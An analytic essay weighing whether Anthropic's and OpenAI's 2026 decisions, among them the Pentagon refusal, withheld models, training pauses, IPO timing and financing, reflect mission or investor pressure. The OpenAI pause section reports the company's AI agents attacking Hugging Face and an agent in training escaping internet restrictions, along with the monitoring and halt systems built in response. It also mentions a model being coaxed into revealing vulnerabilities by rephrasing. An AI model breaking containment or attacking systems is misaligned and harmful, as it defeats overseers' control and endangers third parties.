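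### The announcement during the share listing

Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the wording through three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and by then it was also warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

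Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Securities law is a good explanation for the disclosure, because a company can be taken to court for hiding an important risk from people buying its shares. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so the disclosure could also attract investors even if it worried safety researchers. It therefore hardly favours either account.

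Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this point it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and outperform the outside hackers it pays to find weaknesses in its safeguards. Much of this was already under way. Anthropic had started the security projects by April, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the last of these goals on 6 October. The industry-wide list goes further and would likely require security that can withstand well-resourced states. Version 2.2 barred Anthropic from training or deploying a model beyond its thresholds without the required safeguards, but let it lower those safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

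Under the new rules, Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, and its duty to get an outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, apply when it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic based its determination on expectations about unnamed future models, and the day before making it public, the company had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not cross the threshold. Because of this gap in the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the outside review is now compulsory or when it will become so.

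Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic had already called for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei did so in September, during METR's investigation, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In October Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

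Eadicicco (2026) reports that on 30 November, after the listing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its listed plans for the threshold on AI that speeds up research inside the company did not require this, so the pause is better evidence for the mission account than anything Anthropic did merely to comply with its policy. However, the pause was only partial, because Anthropic can still use unreleased models for that research.

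## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026

On 24 February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to give up two limits on military use of its models. The department was one of Anthropic's customers, and it made the demand on the same day that Anthropic's new policy dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded it as a risk to national security.

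### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic had given the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers and let it use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But Anthropic had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It could not enforce these limits itself, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use.

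In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not have prevented the surveillance he feared.

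### The ultimatum and the refusal

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's affiliates or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Claude essential to national security and compelling Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

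Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The two sides kept negotiating after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft, "I think we are very close here." If Anthropic had softened either limit in that draft, its refusal was less firm than it looked in public.

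### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticizing them, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from all business with it. She also found that Anthropic could not access a model once the department was running it, which undercut the fear of sabotage.

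But Anthropic lost its case in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeal court ruled two to one on 25 September to uphold the exclusion under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson objected that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

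On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

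### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI listed three "red lines", including a ban on using its technology for mass domestic surveillance. The Intercept (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's principles also required "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", and that the department had agreed to put both principles into the contract.

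However, the contract lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", among other conditions. This is close to the wording Anthropic had refused. If the red lines go no further than current law, they would allow the government to analyse records it can legally buy. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". On 3 March Altman announced additions to the agreement. According to Townhall, he said the department had also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a change to the contract.

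OpenAI's better argument was that it could enforce its terms. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with safety software that it ran itself, and not on the devices where an autonomous weapon might need them. It could then check for violations, which Anthropic could not do. Anthropic had stricter wording and OpenAI may have had stronger technical controls, but outsiders cannot check how well those controls work, so it is hard to say which arrangement would have prevented more misuse.

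Much less is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" wording in their new contracts too, and he told Amodei that the department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. This suggests neither company objected to the same two uses, but their contracts could still contain narrower limits.

### What the refusal looked likely to cost

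If the department spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, the contract was worth $100 million a year, or at most 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had earlier given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the whole defence contract. Because that decision pleased the American government, it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would defy that government.

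Hegseth's threat against sales to other customers was much more serious. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It was asking a court for protection at the time, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. But when the appeal court refused to suspend the designation in April, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

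| Possible loss | Size | Share of February's annualized revenue | How likely it looked on 26 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence contract | Up to $100 million a year | 0.7% | Almost certain |
| Sales to federal agencies and defence contractors | At least $2 billion in 2026, on Anthropic's estimate | 14% | Hegseth had threatened it |
| Chips and cloud services from companies that also supply the military | Potentially the whole business | Up to 100% | Within the threat, but doubtful in law |

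The last of these would have been a disaster for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia works with the military and sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have ended those sales. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's cloud computing, also work with the military. But the law Hegseth cited in the designation letter covers only certain military computer systems, so Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably expect a court to narrow the ban.

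Suppose that Amodei gave the second loss a one in four chance and ignored the third. These are invented odds. The expected cost would be

$0.1 billion + 0.25 × $2 billion = $0.6 billion,

or about 4 percent of annualized revenue. That is a lot of money, but at Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth, revenue rose by that much in about a week. The $30 billion it had just raised would also have carried it through a bad year.

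### What investors and suppliers did

The dependence account predicts that Anthropic's backers would press it to settle, because Hegseth was threatening their investment and, for some, their own military business. Judge Lin noted that worried investors had contacted the company, but did not say that any had asked it to give in.

Some investors supported Anthropic in court, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network, but none is among its largest backers. TechNet (2026) and other technology trade associations also filed a brief supporting it. A company that sells to the military has good reason to let an association object on its behalf, so the brief is only weak evidence of what any one supplier wanted.

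Anthropic's largest backers continued to support it after the refusal. By June, Amazon had committed up to $25 billion on top of its earlier investments. Particle News reports a $65 billion funding round roughly three months after the refusal, which valued the company at about $965 billion. Investors may have admired the refusal, or merely tolerated it because sales were rising so fast.

In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, relays media reports that the ban followed a warning from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had reportedly got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and the company took the finding to the White House. According to some reports, Amazon told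 Anthropic first. Amazon may have acted out of concern, but it also sells models that compete with Anthropic's.

There is little evidence that the export controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth wrote that weekend that every passing day proved the department right to have "kicked Anthropic out", which shows that he saw the two as connected, but not that the dispute caused the controls. The reported security finding is enough to explain the controls, which the government later lifted.

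### The warning to shareholders

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety and regulation "could subject us to heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company listed investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble over employees' visas among the possible results. It also said it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy.

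Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a further warning that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. The warning had some basis, since lawyers at Blank Rome advised military contractors after the September ruling to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

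Securities law is reason enough for these warnings, as it was for the disclosure about AI research, so they do not show that Anthropic had lost much. Anthropic also said it intended to keep speaking out, which is slightly better evidence for the mission account because investors might have preferred silence. But Mowshowitz thought that in the same document Anthropic played down how much it was willing to give up for safety.

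### Principle or good business

Self-interest, rather than the company's mission, can also explain the refusal. The department supplied little of Anthropic's revenue, while employees, other customers and the public might reward a company that stood up to it. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, which suggests that its own staff might have resigned if it had given in.

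This explanation and the mission account both predict a refusal on 26 February, but they predict different responses once the government's measures frightened Anthropic's customers. A company protecting its reputation would be expected to look for a way out, and one acting on principle to keep the limits.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic went to court instead of accepting the department's terms, and it still had not accepted them in June, when the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude. This refusal favours the mission account, though less than it would have if the full measures had lasted. Judge Lin suspended them after a month,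 so Anthropic never had to choose between the two limits and billions of dollars in actual losses.

The reputation explanation also predicts that sales would hold up, and they did. Annualized revenue more than tripled between February and the end of May, to $47 billion. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, it would have reached only about $25 billion. New models could explain the extra growth as easily as goodwill could. The mission explanation makes no prediction about sales, so strong sales are not evidence against it. Amodei's expectations in February matter more than the later sales, because he could not have known then that customers would stay.

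Anthropic's decision to argue in public is harder to interpret. If Judge Lin is right that officials were punishing criticism, Anthropic might have lost only the contract by refusing quietly. Publicity was the best way to win admirers, but also to warn people about surveillance, as Amodei had been doing in essays and interviews. News reports based on unnamed sources had already made the dispute public, so Anthropic may not have been able to keep it quiet.

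Two other facts are better evidence that the founders' purpose mattered. Anthropic had imposed both limits long before it knew what it would lose by keeping them, so it did not invent them to win admiration in 2026. And OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, even though it needed the department's money about as little as Anthropic did and had to recruit from the same pool of researchers. The difference between the two companies therefore probably came from their leaders' beliefs. OpenAI had an extra commercial reason to agree, however, because it could take over work that Anthropic was losing.

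The department's dependence on Anthropic may have made the refusal easier. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and Hegseth's threat to compel it to supply Claude implied that the department would find the model hard to replace. Amodei may have expected him to back down. Instead, the department found other suppliers, as Emerson's theory would predict. It announced in June that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

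The refusal is fairly strong evidence for the mission account. Anthropic gave up a contract and risked much more to keep limits it had set in advance, against the wishes of a customer with unusual power to hurt it. But the refusal does not show that Anthropic would do the same however much it stood to lose. In the same week, it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. That promise protected against dangers its founders considered far greater, but it could one day have stopped the company from selling its best models.

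## Models held back and training paused, 2026

In early April 2026, about six weeks after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organizations it had selected. Later that year OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and Altman postponed the company's stock market listing, giving safety as a reason. All three decisions looked expensive, but they support the mission account only if the delays really hurt the companies and commercial reasons don't explain the decisions just as well.

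### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it held the model back because it was skilled at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Criminals with access to the model could have used such flaws to break into important systems. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix them first.

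The lab first gave access to the model to 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included the lab's investors Amazon and Google and its chip supplier Nvidia. Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were also partners. The dependence account predicts early access for investors and suppliers, but a lab that cared only about security would have chosen most of these companies too, because they are responsible for a large part of the world's software.

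Anthropic charged participants $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated, and set aside $100 million in credits to cover their use. Participants could reach the model directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic therefore limited who could use the model, but not where they could buy it. A lab could limit access this way even under a contract, like one FTC staff described, that kept it from launching on its own service first.

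By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this more powerful class that anyone could use (Fortune, 2026). The public had waited about nine weeks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 the same day but still limited it to vetted partners. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is also restricted to vetted security experts and life scientists.

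### Caution or a shortage of compute

Anthropic may have lacked the compute to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. Its sales were growing very fast that spring, and it needed chips to serve those customers. The model's high price suggests that it was expensive to run, although a company can also charge a lot for something nobody else sells. If Anthropic's chips were already fully used, it would have lost few sales by holding the model back, because it could use the same chips to sell access to other versions of Claude.

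However, a lab that is short of compute can release a model and ration it. OpenAI did this in September, when heavy use of its new model, Astra, strained its capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to protect the service for existing ones. Anthropic could have used a waiting list or a higher price. Instead it chose customers for their role in protecting software and gave them enough credits to buy 800 billion output tokens at the listed price. If two of its later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cost about the same to run, a chip shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic would sell the first to everybody and the second only to vetted partners.

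Publicity is another possible motive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement to that of GPT-2 in 2019, which OpenAI also promoted by describing its dangers while withholding it. A warning that a model is too powerful to sell is good advertising, especially for a company that filed for a stock market listing within two months. But the 10,000 flaws the partners found suggest that the danger was real. A data leak had also revealed the model's existence in March, so Anthropic would have had to explain why customers couldn't buy it.

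The decision is moderate evidence for the mission account. A shortage of compute probably reduced the sales Anthropic lost by holding the model back, but it doesn't explain whom Anthropic chose to give access to. Anthropic's internal forecasts from March would help show how much revenue it gave up. If they showed enough capacity for a general launch, Anthropic turned down nine weeks of sales of its best model.

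### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, also gives as a reason early evidence that Astra, a model then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

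Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced the pause, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Customers could still use its existing products.

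OpenAI also tightened its rules for the research that resumed. It isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about a fifth as much compute as the work it covers. This ongoing use of compute is better evidence of a change in priorities than a two-week pause.

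OpenAI had promised some of this before it knew what it would have to give up. Fortune reported in July that the company's framework committed it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI only partly kept this promise, because some training of Astra continued under the strictest safeguards. Some safety experts thought the models that attacked Hugging Face might already have crossed the company's own limits, which would mean the halt came late.

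The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was its first to reach the Critical level, and released it with stronger safeguards two days later. That weekend OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

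OpenAI began another pause on 20 September, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This pause was broader, covering the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It lasted 11 days, until 1 October (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

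After the pause, OpenAI cut off live internet access for frontier models in training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. During the pause, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, structured arguments from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI called this standard an aspiration. By November, a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. People or monitoring software still have to notice the problem and give the order.

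Self-interest could explain much of this. After one of its experiments led to an attack on another company, OpenAI could expect lawsuits and investigations if there was another, and California did sue in November. Even investors who cared only about their money would have wanted better containment. Pressure from employees may also have contributed. Three weeks before OpenAI announced the August pause, 330 of its staff signed a letter about slowing AI development. OpenAI did not say in August whether its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, had played any part.

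The September pause may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to. The company was short of compute for paying customers that month, so it could have used some of the idle chips to serve them, if the hardware was suitable.

Competition is a weaker explanation for the pauses, because it should have pushed OpenAI to carry on. Anthropic made no matching pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" while its closest rival kept going. The pauses are weak evidence for the mission account. They show that OpenAI would give up some speed to prevent another accident, but an accident would have hurt its investors as well as the public.

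### The postponed stock market listing

On 12 September, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. Altman had told Fortune the day before that the safety situation made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". He wanted to work out what safety would require, and how companies and governments could cooperate on it, while OpenAI was still private. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also quotes him as saying the company needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

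OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait, and these came first. In June, The Decoder relayed a New York Times report that the company was leaning towards going public in 2027. Altman reportedly wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, compared with $730 billion in its last private funding round. Advisers worried about volatile markets and the weak performance of SpaceX's shares. Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* argues that investors would want several more quarters of results to judge whether the company could afford its commitments.

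However, Altman had given the safety reason before September. When OpenAI filed draft papers for a listing in June, it said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026)). He also told employees that progress on self-improving AI might be a reason to stay private, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He may have believed both reasons. But a company with no interest in safety would probably have waited too, so the postponement is weak evidence for either account.

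It did disappoint one important funder, SoftBank, whose shares fell by more than 12 percent in a day after the June report. Quartz (2026) reports that SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI and had a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term debt that a borrower expects to replace with other funding. An early listing would have made SoftBank's stake easier to sell or borrow against, but SoftBank would also gain from waiting if the price was higher later.

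Private investors made the delay affordable. According to Quartz, OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025. SoftBank's promise in February 2026 of another $30 billion would cover a gap of that size for well over a year. A company without such backers might have had to list in a bad market or cut its spending. This fits the evidence from airlines and factories, where accidents and injuries tended to rise when companies were short of cash. In this respect, companies may need plentiful funding to be cautious.

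But OpenAI used its money to take on large obligations. Quartz puts its infrastructure commitments at roughly $600 billion up to 2030, and Morningstar at $1.15 trillion. These obligations don't shrink if sales slow. By the autumn, investors were also offering OpenAI less than it had hoped. A company with ample capital can therefore afford a delay this year, but the contracts that capital supports make a delay harder to afford in a few years.

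Postponing a listing does not improve safety by itself. It would matter if OpenAI had then done something that public shareholders would have prevented. OpenAI paused its training nine days after Altman's interview, but a listed company can hold back too. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and Eadicicco reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. New OpenAI shareholders also could not vote out its directors, whom the nonprofit appoints, but they could sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' stakes and make it more expensive to raise money.

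### Why both companies want to slow down together

OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks. Leaders at both companies say a much longer slowdown would have to include their rivals. Anthropic had already made this argument when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

As an invented example, suppose a long pause would cost a lab $3 billion if its rivals carried on, but only $300 million if they stopped too, because customers would have no better model to switch to. A mission-led lab might value the reduced risk at $2 billion if it paused alone and $8 billion if every lab paused, while a funder-led lab might value it at $100 million and $400 million respectively. Neither lab would pause alone, but both would join a general pause. A lab's support for joint action is therefore poor evidence of its motives, even if the argument for joint action is sound.

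In June, Anthropic began to argue publicly for a joint slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company wanted all the leading labs, including itself, to prepare for one in case models began to build their own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the proposal came days after Anthropic filed for a stock market listing. The timing might suggest that Anthropic wanted publicity or hoped to slow its rivals, but a company preparing to sell shares also takes a risk when it tells investors that its main product may have to improve more slowly.

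Employees took up the idea in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. By the evening of 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Pachocki was among the first names. The letter said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, and they did not commit their employers to anything.

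Pressure from staff grew in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace and promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. He said companies like his had previously asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, because nothing stronger seemed possible. He thought Mythos Preview and other evidence of AI's power had changed that.

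Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on the day Coxon resigned, saying the United States could not pause because China would not. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubted the companies themselves. He wrote that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite. His point suggests judging the companies less by their essays than by whether their lobbyists support binding limits when a legislature is about to vote on them.

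### Antitrust law and the form of a pact

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit supply. A promise by the leading labs to train weaker models or delay releases could count as such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let the labs discuss safety together. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver, though he told Fortune in September that a pact might be close.

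On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treated the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. The case looks hard to win on public statements alone, since rivals can reach the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. Altman's remark about a pact is evidence that the companies were talking, but it also implies that they had not yet agreed.

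The subscribers' worry is still reasonable, because a joint slowdown could protect the leading labs from being overtaken and save them a lot of money on research. Their investors might therefore welcome it for reasons unrelated to safety. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety discussions are legal without protecting an agreement to reduce competition.

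The labs would still have to agree on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman explained three industry proposals to employees in October, and predicts that it will be difficult to get every frontier developer to accept one. OpenAI has said it will work on voluntary standards with or without government support. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

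Pachocki had proposed a way to measure such a limit a week earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he suggested perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives each one in three has a perplexity of 3. The labs could agree not to train any model to a perplexity below a certain value, measured on the same text.

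A limit based on perplexity would be fairly easy to check, even before a lab gives the model any tools. But perplexity mainly reflects what a model learns from reading text. Reinforcement learning can make the same model much better at programming or breaking into computers without improving its text predictions, so a lab could respect the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

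## Anthropic's financing and stock market listing, 2023–2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest stock market listing on record. Over the previous three years the company had taken money from cloud companies, chip makers, foreign governments and investment funds, and its founders had tried to stop any of them from gaining control. The founders kept a majority of the shareholder votes, but they also committed Anthropic to about $900 billion of future spending, much of it with companies that own its shares.

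### Amazon, Google and the Gulf states

Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, and Google invested over the same period. Both companies also sold Anthropic computing power. Amazon invested partly through convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. By the time of the listing, it held $6.2 billion of these notes, which could convert into about 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that those shares were worth $152.8 billion at the listing price. Amazon therefore has a very large financial interest in Anthropic's share price, although it has no vote.

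Money from the Gulf states was harder to justify, because Dario Amodei had argued that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. In July 2025, Wired reported on a memo in which he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He said he was not thrilled that this would probably enrich dictators. But the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He also recognized that investors could gain some soft power over Anthropic if it hoped they would invest again.

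Fortune (2026) lists state investment funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers. One of them, Abu Dhabi's MGX, co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026).

The memo is good evidence that Anthropic's need for capital changed whose money it would accept. Amodei still saw the drawback as real, so this was not what Emerson called cost reduction. However, he gave up a preference about who should profit from Anthropic, not a safeguard on its models. A founder who believed that safety required a careful lab at the frontier might have made the same choice, so the memo is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a safety decision that its funders disliked.

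### Bills that do not depend on use

Anthropic's prospectus gave the first detailed account of what the company owes its suppliers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) examined the October version, and *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea) reported the figures in the final one.

| Supplier | Minimum in October | Minimum in November | Contract runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
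| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | $47.2 billion | June 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, but cancellable | Up to $120.5 billion, but cancellable | 2029 |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $278.5 billion, however much capacity it uses. It can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Further contracts, including a five-year equipment lease from the chip maker Broadcom for about $125 billion, bring the total to about $900 billion.

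SpaceXAI's contracts are more flexible. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once all the capacity was available. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore end these payments within months if it decided to slow down, but SpaceXAI, which also builds competing models, could withdraw the capacity just as quickly.

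Minimum commitments also give Anthropic some protection, because Google and Amazon can't easily send promised chips to someone else. But Anthropic needs enough revenue every year to pay for them.

Most of Anthropic's customers have not committed to keep buying. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or $13.1 billion, in the first half of 2026. Many of them can use less or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and it was offering discounts to customers who committed to minimum spending over several years.

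Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use or for their products, so each has influence over Anthropic as a customer as well as a supplier and shareholder. Any of them could reduce its purchases without breaking a computing contract or casting a shareholder vote.

### Funding tied to revenue and computing

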